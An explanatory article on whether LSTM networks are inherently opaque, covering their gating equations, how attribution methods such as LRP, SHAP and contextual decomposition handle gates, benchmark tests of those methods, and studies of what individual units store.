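# Is the opacity of LSTM networks a fundamental limit or a gap in current explanation tools?

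## What is an LSTM, and why is it called a black box?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, a river's daily flow or a patient's blood pressure over a week. It is recurrent, meaning it processes one item at a time and applies the same weights (the numbers set by training) at every step. It also keeps a list of numbers as its memory, which it updates at each step from the current input and the old memory, so an early item can still affect an output hundreds of steps later.

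*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM to fix a problem in training recurrent networks. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and in older recurrent networks each step multiplied that signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, and if it is above 1, the signal grows exponentially. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave each memory cell a connection to itself with a weight of exactly 1, which passes the signal back unchanged, and added gates to control what enters and leaves the cell. Their networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

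Transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots, have since replaced LSTMs in most language work, but LSTMs remain common where the data are measurements over time. In *AIFL* (2026), Taccari, Tazi and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained a standard single-layer LSTM on data from 18,588 river basins to forecast streamflow ten days ahead. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) uses as its baseline a two-LSTM model from Google's operational flood forecasting system. LSTMs are also used on hospital data. In *A long short-term memory network with SHAP interpretability for dynamic prediction* (2026), Lei, Xia and colleagues predict delirium in intensive care from 24 variables tracked daily. *FIR-LSTM*, a 2025 model for withdrawal syndrome in children's intensive care, had lower losses than the transformer and convolutional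 models it was compared with.

### The equations

Write $x_t$ for the vector of inputs at step $t$. The network carries two vectors forward: the cell state $c_t$, which is its internal memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of that memory it exposes to the next step and the next layer. Each has one coordinate per unit. The standard equations, which Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, set out in nearly this form, are:

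$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ hold the weights on the input, the matrices $U$ hold the weights on the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b$ are constant offsets called biases. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

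The first three lines compute the gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal, and each unit has its own three. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state passes into $h_t$.

The 1997 version had no forget gate. Its cells had a fixed self-connection of 1, so their states tended to keep growing on a continuous stream of input (*Understanding LSTM*, 2019). Researchers added the forget gate to address this, and it was the first major change to the design (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, *LSTM*, 2015). Engineers now usually start training with the forget gates almost fully open. The flood model above, for example, begins with a forget-gate bias of 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, where 1 is fully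 open.

### Unrolling the memory

The update for $c_t$ refers to $c_{t-1}$, which refers to $c_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start. Levy and colleagues substitute each line into the next and get a plain sum. With $c_0 = 0$:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

The memory at step $t$ is the sum of everything the network has written to it, with each write multiplied by every later forget gate. Since no gate exceeds 1, the weight on an old write can only shrink over time.

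One unit over three steps is enough to see it. Start with an empty cell and write 0.8 at step 1.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New write | Cell state | What remains of the write at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 | −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.335 + 0.3 = 0.635 | 0.3 |

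The last column adds up to 0.635, the final cell state. If the output gate at step 3 is 0.5, the unit's hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.635), or about 0.28. The column seems to explain the cell state completely, with the first input responsible for 0.36 of the 0.635.

An input's share of the stored value may not equal its full effect, because the gates themselves depend on earlier inputs. At step 3, every gate and the candidate value depend on $h_2$, which carries traces of steps 1 and 2. Suppose the first input had been one that wrote nothing. Subtracting the original input's share of 0.36 gives a final value of 0.275. But a different first input also changes the hidden state, which may change the later gates. If the input gate at step 3 were now 0.1 instead of 0.6, the cell would end at −0.025 + 0.05 = 0.025, and the first input would have made a difference of 0.61. Both figures are correct,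 but 0.36 is the share that arrived through the first write with all gates held fixed, while 0.61 includes the first input's effect on the later gates.

In a full layer, the problem extends across units because every gate depends on the hidden state of every unit. An input stored by one unit can affect another by closing its forget gate, without ever appearing as a term in that other unit's sum.

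### What "black box" means here

When people call a neural network a black box, they usually mean that nobody understands its workings, even where anybody can inspect them. In engineering, the term means a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. An LSTM is not a black box in the engineering sense, because anyone who has the file can print every weight, halt the computation at any step and read off every gate. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes a network that predicts sepsis, whose mapping from patient to risk score is mathematically exact but interpretable "only in the trivial sense that we can trace the computation". The table above is such a trace. It shows how every digit of 0.635 was computed, but not whether the unit stands for snow on the ground, an open bracket or nothing we have a name for.

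Researchers who call LSTMs black boxes disagree, often without noticing, about why the networks are opaque. Gupta, Qureshi and Longo, in *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM*, class LSTMs as "black-box" models and count this as an obstacle to their use in healthcare and finance. *Beyond Word Importance*, which introduced contextual decomposition (a method for splitting an LSTM's output among words and phrases), attributes the label to "our inability to describe these relationships", meaning the complex, nonlinear relationships that LSTMs learn. That wording places the problem with the people studying the networks. *Sequential Interpretability*, a review by Shickel and Rashidi (2020), leans towards placing it in the models themselves, and says the layered nonlinearities that hinder explanation are also why the models work so well. This seems to imply a permanent trade-off between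 performance and explainability, although most of the review surveys ways to explain the same models.

Lei and colleagues describe the interpretability deficit as "inherent in deep learning models", then propose that SHAP, a standard software library, can make their LSTM's decision logic transparent. These claims conflict, because a deficit that software can remove is not inherent. Which claim is too strong depends on what "transparent" means.

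### What a person may want explained

An accurate model can still lead to harmful decisions, and its accuracy score alone won't reveal the problem. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

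People who try to explain an LSTM look for different things. A forecaster whose LSTM has just predicted a flood for Thursday may want to know whether that prediction came from yesterday's rain or last week's warm spell. An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. SHAP produces attributions by dividing a prediction among the inputs under a rule from game theory. Lei and colleagues averaged SHAP scores over their patients and found that mechanical ventilation dominated the predictions for the first three days, while blood acidity and a score for organ failure dominated from the fourth to the sixth. A clinician can use that result, but it does not show which units held the information or what the gates did with it.

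The forecaster may instead want to know how the model stores information about winter snow and uses it to predict flow during the thaw. A mechanistic explanation would identify the units that store this information and the gates that release it, and show how together they produce the predicted spring rise in flow. She could then test the explanation by ablation, which means switching those units off and checking that the model no longer predicts the spring rise but that its other predictions change little.

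The most demanding kind of explanation describes the whole network well enough to predict what it will do on rivers and weather it hasn't been tested on. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction between local explanations, which cover a single prediction, and global ones, which cover a model's behaviour across a dataset. Even a perfect attribution for one day's prediction may not show how the network will behave the next day, so a successful local explanation doesn't provide a global one.

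Lipton's paper divides the subject differently, into transparency and post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works, while post-hoc explanations extract useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its workings. This division has become the usual one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) restates it as the difference between how a model functions and how and why it behaved as it did.

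Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

The single unit in the table is simulatable, since it took only about six multiplications. Each LSTM in the flood model has 256 units, so its four $U$ matrices hold 262,144 weights. Over 180 days of weather, the window Taccari and colleagues use, a layer of that size needs about 47 million multiplications for those weights alone. A person doing one a second without sleep would take eighteen months, so the layer is not simulatable in practice. Lipton argues that this has little to do with neural networks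 as such. A linear model with enough variables or a deep enough decision tree fails the same test, and he concludes that either may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

After-the-fact explanations carry a different risk. Lipton describes a system in which one network plays a game and a second is trained on human players' explanations to put the strategy into words. The second network's sentences may be plausible and still misdescribe how the first network chose its moves. A faithful explanation describes what the network does, not just what seems plausible to a reader. Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should first define the term, and by that standard "LSTMs are black boxes" is incomplete on its own. The mechanistic explanations that many researchers now look for fit both sides of his division between transparency and after-the-fact explanation, since they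 start from a trained network but try to describe how it works internally. Lipton allowed for such overlap.

### Four claims in one argument

The dispute over whether LSTMs must stay opaque mixes up four claims. Almost any combination of them could be true, and each needs different evidence.

A computational limit would mean that no algorithm, or no fast one, can produce the explanation wanted. Establishing such a limit requires proof, and theorists have shown that some questions about recurrent networks are undecidable and others intractable. These theorems matter here only if they cover networks that run on real computers with finite precision and concern an explanation that somebody wants. Even then, a worst-case result leaves room for an algorithm that succeeds on the networks people actually train, and such an algorithm would be the best evidence against a fundamental limit. *Interpretability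 Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful scores of input importance may be impossible to compute after a network has been trained. If so, the forecaster cannot get that kind of answer to her question about Thursday, though her question about snow is still open.

Others argue that the limit is architectural, meaning that gated recurrence itself makes LSTMs harder to explain than other networks. This could be tested by comparing networks with and without gates on the same task, at similar size and accuracy, using the same methods of analysis. The claim would gain support if explanations of the LSTM were consistently less faithful. There is already some reason to doubt it. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) describes a river model, the MCP, in which gates much like an LSTM's control the flow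 out of a store of water. The model conserves mass and its internal states keep a physical meaning, so gating alone does not make a memory unreadable. However, the paper also notes that simple, physically interpretable models can be less accurate than an LSTM.

The eighteen months of multiplication hint at a limit of size, meaning that any faithful explanation would be too long for a person to understand. They don't establish one, because a long computation can have a short description. Evidence for the limit would be a network whose behaviour depends on thousands of small contributions, so that every attempt at a shorter account loses accuracy. A short account that predicts the network's behaviour on new data would be evidence against it. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) attempts a short account. Its method compresses a hydrological LSTM's internal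 state into a small vocabulary of concepts such as "Snowmelt" and "Flash Flood", on the hypothesis that the reasoning of complex models is intrinsically low-dimensional. Because the method assumes this hypothesis, proof would have to come from how much of the LSTM's behaviour survives the compression.

Finally, the opacity may only reflect a gap in tools, in which case better methods would make the same networks understandable. The best evidence for this would be a successful explanation of a previously opaque trained LSTM, without retraining or redesign, and with an ablation or similar intervention to show that the explanation is faithful. The record so far is mixed. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* finds few cases in which after-the-fact explanations have been consistently faithful. It also expresses scepticism about probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some quantity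 from a network's internal state. These failures are only weak evidence against the tools-gap view, since its defenders can always appeal to a method that nobody has invented yet. A proven limit on the kind of explanation wanted would be much stronger evidence.

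## Can an LSTM's output be traced to particular inputs?

In the three-step example, input 2 contributed only −0.025 to the final cell state of 0.635, but removing it could change the result by much more. Suppose that removing it raises the forget gate from 0.9 to 1 at step 2 and from 0.5 to 1 at step 3, with all else unchanged. (A real gate only comes close to 1.) The 0.8 written at step 1 is then kept in full, and adding the 0.3 written at step 3 gives a final cell state of 1.1, which is 0.465 higher than before.

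Almost all of that change comes from the first write. Input 2 had partly closed the forget gates, which cut the first write from 0.8 to 0.36, a loss of 0.44. It is unclear which input this loss should be attributed to, because input 2 closed the gates, but there would have been nothing to forget without input 1's write. A product has no natural division between its factors, so every attribution method needs a rule for dividing it. The table applies four such rules to the example, assuming that only input 2 moves the forget gates and that input 1 acts only through its write. All four rules assign 0.3 to input 3.

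| Rule | Method that uses it | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the gates fixed | Relevance propagation | 0.36 | −0.025 | 0.335 |
| Remove one input at a time | Occlusion | 0.36 | −0.465 | −0.105 |
| Add the inputs in every order and average | SHAP | 0.58 | −0.245 | 0.335 |
| Score each input alone and list the interaction separately | Contextual decomposition | 0.8 | −0.025 | 0.775, with an interaction of −0.44 |

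All four rows describe the same unit correctly, and they disagree about input 2 by a factor of almost twenty.

### How each method treats a gate

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Researchers often call a set of these scores a saliency map. When a gate $g$ multiplies a signal $s$, the derivative of the product is $g s' + s g'$, so the gradient includes an input's effect through the gate. But $g'$ contains the factor $g(1-g)$, which is 0.25 for a half-open gate and about 0.001 for a gate at 0.999. An input that has pushed a gate firmly open or shut can therefore score close to zero, because a small change to that input barely moves the gate. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value.

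Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $\bar{x}$ to the real input $x$. With $S$ for the network's output score, input $i$ receives:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

If a gate closes somewhere along the path, the average includes the effect. But the scores now depend on the reference, and text has no obvious one. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu got reasonable values only after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators. They settled on a string of full stops as the reference, but numerical problems still made the scores unusable for about 6% of their Yelp reviews.

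Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the values that produced it. Where a layer adds things up, each value receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the sum $z_j$, $R_j$ is the relevance that $z_j$ has already received, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero. The final scores add up to the output, except for what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb.

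A gate multiplies instead of adding, so this formula doesn't cover it. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) proposed giving the signal all of the product's relevance and the gate none. The gate's size still matters, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layers above. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend the rule with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. Since a sigmoid gate never reaches zero, that point lies where the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, so the gate's term drops out. The argument is exact only if a linear function replaces the tanh on the signal. Other researchers have split the relevance between gate and signal equally or in proportion to their values.

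Contextual decomposition can score whole phrases. Murdoch, Liu and Yu pick a phrase and split both state vectors in two at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts hold everything that involves other words. To keep the split going from one step to the next, they also have to split the gates, and a sigmoid or tanh of a sum doesn't fall apart into one piece per term. Their solution is to give each term the change it causes when it joins the sum, averaged over the orders in which the terms could join. For two terms inside a tanh, the first receives:

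$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If $y_1$ is 2 and $y_2$ is −1, the pieces are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. Once the input gate, forget gate and candidate are each a sum of pieces, the products in the cell update expand into cross-terms. Terms that combine two pieces from the phrase, or a piece from the phrase with a bias, go into $\beta$, and terms that combine the phrase with another word go into $\gamma$. The output gate stays whole because splitting it did not improve the results. At the last step, the network's output weights turn $\beta_T$ into the phrase's score.

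In the three-step example, if the biases alone would hold the forget gates open, input 1 scores 0.8 by itself, and inputs 1 and 2 score 0.335 as one phrase. Subtracting the two inputs' separate scores from their joint score leaves an interaction of −0.44, which the other three rules either include in an input's total or leave out.

SHAP and other sampling methods run the network repeatedly with some inputs replaced by background values, without examining its internals. Each run recomputes the gates, so the gates need no special rule. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input is added to those already present, taken over all orders of adding them. In the example, input 1 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes after input 2, so its Shapley value is 0.58. *TempShap* (2026) traces sampling estimates of this value to 2009 and credits Lundberg and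 Lee with uniting several attribution methods under the name SHAP in 2017.

The number of possible subsets doubles with every added input, so practical versions test only a sample. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial forecasting, explained its LSTMs with KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to the outputs for sampled subsets. In its repeated fits, it explained 150 observations using 25 background points. For feedforward and convolutional networks, a faster method that runs backwards through the layers allowed it to explain 800 observations using 300 background points.

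TimeSHAP adapts KernelSHAP to sequences by scoring whole time steps or whole variables, so it has far fewer items to combine. LEMNA, a 2018 method for security software, perturbs an input many times and fits a mixture of linear regressions to the network's responses, with a penalty that pushes neighbouring inputs towards similar weights. Both have a weakness common to all removal methods, since a sequence with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

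### Arithmetic with known answers

To test which rules are faithful, researchers need a network whose correct attribution they already know. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence that also contained distractors. For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single unit and 17 trainable parameters, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They then computed attributions on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the networks' mean squared error was still below 0.0001. A correct attribution gives the distractors a score of zero. For the subtraction $n_a - n_b$, the scores should rise with the first number and fall with the second.

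Four methods were almost perfect on addition: gradient × input, occlusion, LRP that assigns no relevance to gates, and contextual decomposition. Their scores correlated above 99.9% with the numbers, and more than 99.6% of the relevance fell on the two positions that mattered. The four methods performed differently on subtraction.

| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number (ideal 100%) | Correlation with second number (ideal −100%) | Relevance on the two numbers (ideal 100%) |
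|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP, nothing to gates | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, half to gates | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

The order of the two numbers doesn't matter for addition, but it does for subtraction, so a network that subtracts has to use its gates to track the order. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the networks were never trained on sequences with only one marked number. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because nearly saturated gates make its linear pieces inaccurate. Its $\beta$ and $\gamma$ still add up exactly to the hidden state, so an exact sum doesn't guarantee a faithful attribution.

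In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that LRP's results on these tasks get worse when the LSTM has more units, possibly because the network starts to store the numbers in its gates. A rule that gives gates no relevance would miss anything stored there.

In an example from the same work, an agent in a small grid game earns reward only for coins collected after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gates, to predict the final reward. In the trained network, the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter. LRP that assigned no relevance to gates gave credit to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though coins earn nothing without it. When the researchers let relevance flow through the gate, under either the equal or the proportional rule, the moneybag received credit.

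Those two rules had failed the arithmetic test badly. Which rule is faithful therefore depends on how a particular network uses its gates, and someone who knew that would already have much of the mechanistic explanation.

### Deleting words and scoring phrases

Nobody knows the correct attribution for real text, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. One test is to delete the words that a method ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. Arras and colleagues did this with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. The network was trained to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment, and they removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. On their scale, 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words chosen by occlusion, a method that is nearly the same as the test.

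When the most supportive words were deleted from correctly classified sentences, LRP with no relevance for gates scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66, the squared gradient 35, and LRP with an equal split −3. Deleting the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences should help the network classify them correctly. On this test, LRP scored 49 and contextual decomposition 36.

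Contextual decomposition did well on the deletion test but failed at subtraction, while gradient × input did the reverse. A method can do well at deletion by finding the influential words, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. Deleting words can also break a sentence's grammar, which may cause part of the lost accuracy. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) avoids deletion by having networks predict whether a verb is singular or plural, then checking whether the top-scoring word is the verb's subject. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, did best in that test, both in versions that assign no relevance to gates.

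The tests in *Beyond Word Importance* mainly concern phrases. Its LSTM had 168 units and correctly classified 87.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. Before testing phrases, Murdoch, Liu and Yu compared each word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression, a simple model that ignores word order. The correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.38 for the gradient method. On Yelp reviews, an older decomposition method had a higher correlation than contextual decomposition, 0.56 to 0.52.

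They then looked for reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, and measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients marked 87% of the positive phrases as negative. In "used to be my favorite", only contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score.

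To measure the effect of negation, the researchers took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negating word and the phrase it negates. The remaining interaction score clearly separated negations that turn a phrase positive from those that turn it negative. Occlusion was the only other method that could produce such a score, and many of its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero.

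These results show that the scores match human judgement, which is a weaker property than being faithful to the model. Arras and colleagues object that a bag-of-words regression ignores the word order an LSTM can use, and that labels for isolated phrases ignore the rest of the sentence. An LSTM processing "used to be my favorite" might treat "favorite" as evidence of disappointment. In that case, the methods that marked it negative described the word's role in the sentence, while contextual decomposition described what the phrase would contribute by itself.

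Attributions can still help diagnose mistakes. The five-grade network wrongly judged "it never fails to engage us" to be negative, and LRP showed that "never" had contributed almost nothing. The same network handled "never engages us" correctly. Arras and colleagues think the strong negative sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation. Rewording the sentence could test that guess.

### Early inputs that fade from view

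Most of these tests used short sequences, and the results are worse for long ones. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) argues that an LSTM's saliency map favours the last few time steps. The gradient for an early input is calculated by multiplying the derivatives of all the later steps. If the terms that pass through the recurrent weights vanish, each remaining factor contains the forget gate. Along the cell state, the result is the same product of forget gates that shrinks old writes in the unrolled sum. With forget gates at 0.95, an input 70 steps back keeps 2.8% of its weight; at 0.99, it keeps 49%. Arras and colleagues derive an identical product in LRP scores, so those scores shrink in the same way.

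A fading saliency score is correct if the network has lost the information from that input, so testing the saliency method requires cases in which the network demonstrably kept it. Ismail and colleagues made sequences of random noise, 100 steps long with 100 variables, and raised or lowered a block of values to mark the class. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, which was possible only by using the block. Yet the overlap between its saliency map and the true block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block was at the start, the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, little better than guessing, so a poor saliency map there is not evidence against the method.

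The same bias appeared in tests on brain scans. Each recording covered a person performing a task and then resting, and the scans taken at rest contained no information that models could use to identify the task. Over 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's saliency map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs highlighted by a modified network's saliency map reduced the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so it had been relying on information that its own map had not highlighted.

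The modified network feeds each step a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route back to early steps. Its overlap score on the middle block was 0.124, better than zero but still low. This approach also changes the network itself, so the original LSTM remains as hard to explain as before.

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) published a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They tested ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, on LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers. They generated 70 datasets with planted signals and reported results for models above 95% accuracy. For each method, they masked more and more of the top-scoring inputs and measured how quickly accuracy fell. For the LSTM, no method was clearly distinguishable from a random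 ranking.

The methods also had trouble with the other architectures, usually finding the right time steps but then marking nearly every variable at those steps as important. The forecaster would learn that last Tuesday mattered, but not whether it was because of the rain or the temperature. Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix that works on a trained network. It masks one whole time step at a time and adds up how much all the scores change, does the same for each variable at the steps that pass a threshold, and multiplies the two results. For a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. They report visibly better maps for other architectures, but published scores for the fix only on the convolutional network.

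The benchmark's results are a reason to doubt standard attribution libraries on LSTMs. They don't show whether LSTM outputs are hard to attribute in general, because the benchmark didn't test LRP or contextual decomposition, the two methods built around the LSTM's gates.

Recent work has improved the tests of attribution methods more than it has changed the conclusions about them. *TempShap* still cites the 2020 finding that saliency methods confuse the importance of time steps with that of features, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for testing attributions on synthetic series with known answers. *NVExplain* (2026) compares its own method with TimeSHAP and integrated gradients on forecasting tasks. On weather data, TimeSHAP's scores varied much more from one time lag to the next than the new method's (0.474 against 0.010). Smoother scores are easier to read, but the network's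 real dependence on the past may not be smooth. On another dataset, integrated gradients scored higher than the new method on a faithfulness measure, 76.1% to 67.1%.

The data can also make attribution difficult, because one input may affect another. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) finds that some methods designed for time series cannot tell a direct effect from one that passes through another variable. If Monday's rain raises soil moisture on Tuesday, which raises the river level on Wednesday, such a method may credit the rain with a direct effect on the river.

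### The dispute over attention weights

Some LSTMs have an attention layer, which looks like a built-in attribution. The layer gives the hidden state at each position a weight and outputs the weighted average. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so many people have read them as the importance of each word. *Beyond Word Importance* noted in 2018 that nobody had tested this reading, and that a weight doesn't show which class a word supports.

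In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mainly using bidirectional LSTMs. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For many inputs, they found weights that emphasized entirely different words. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be considered the reason for it.

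Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that swapping in new attention weights for a single input doesn't produce a rival explanation of the model, because a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights. They trained whole adversarial networks to match the original predictions with different attention, and found this harder than the single-input search had suggested. They also gave the original and adversarial attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped that model more, which suggests they carried real information about the words. On some datasets, though, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain very little there.

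The reply shows that attention weights can be one plausible account of a prediction, but Jain and Wallace's objection to treating them as the only one still holds. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* still calls the faithfulness of attention weights contested. They are also harder to interpret in a bidirectional LSTM, because the hidden state at each word contains information about the words around it. A heavy weight on "film" may reflect the "not" two words earlier, and tracing it back to that word means going through the gates again.

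### What a correct attribution leaves out

The subtraction networks are the best case for attribution, with a single unit, a known answer and scores that are almost exactly right. A reader with enough examples could work out that the output is the first marked number minus the second. But the scores would not show how the unit distinguishes the first number from the second. It might flip the sign of its stored value when the second number arrives, or it might use its gates to write the second number differently. Both mechanisms would produce the same scores on every sequence with two marked numbers, but they could give different answers on a sequence with three.

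## What do an LSTM's units and memory store?

To find out how a subtraction network distinguishes its first number from its second, a researcher has to track the unit's value as the network runs. This is easy with one unit, but in a network with hundreds, the researcher must first work out which units to examine. Early researchers coloured text according to the value of one unit at a time and read through it for patterns.

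### Units that match something a reader can see

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. One unit tracked line length. Its value started high after each line break and fell slightly with every character. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

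The quotation unit kept track of a passage about 230 characters long. It could not have learned to do this directly, because the error signal in training ran back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first learned from shorter passages and then generalized to longer ones.

They also measured how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their units accumulated inputs and lost very little. No forget gate was consistently shut. In the first layer, though, most gates were usually at intermediate values, and the researchers could not explain why.

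The evidence for these labels is that a unit switches on where a reader sees a quotation. It would take an intervention to show that the network needs the unit to close the quotation correctly.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, did intervene. They trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each input also changes how the previous hidden state feeds back. It had 4,096 units and was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize positive and negative reviews from the final cell state, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. One unit stood out, and a threshold on its value alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

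Radford and colleagues next fixed this unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1, the output was praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it was mostly complaints, although some included a cheerful sentence like "Great little item." The unit therefore influences the sentiment of the text but does not fully control it.

A unit labeled as tracking sentiment may also track it less well in some kinds of text than in others. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using the whole network scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear model based on short word sequences. The researchers think one reason is that the network was trained only on product reviews and so learned little about things like hospitality.

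### Searching across many units

A few striking units don't show how the rest of the network works. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a visual tool for finding patterns across groups of units. The user selects a phrase, and the tool picks out the units whose values stay above a threshold throughout it. It then searches the dataset for other passages where the same units are above the threshold.

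The researchers tried this on a two-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected a noun phrase, nearly all the matches were other noun phrases, and when they selected the start of a verb phrase, most matches were verb phrases. The network had learned the difference without any grammatical labels. In a statistical check outside the tool, the on-off patterns also separated the two kinds of phrase.

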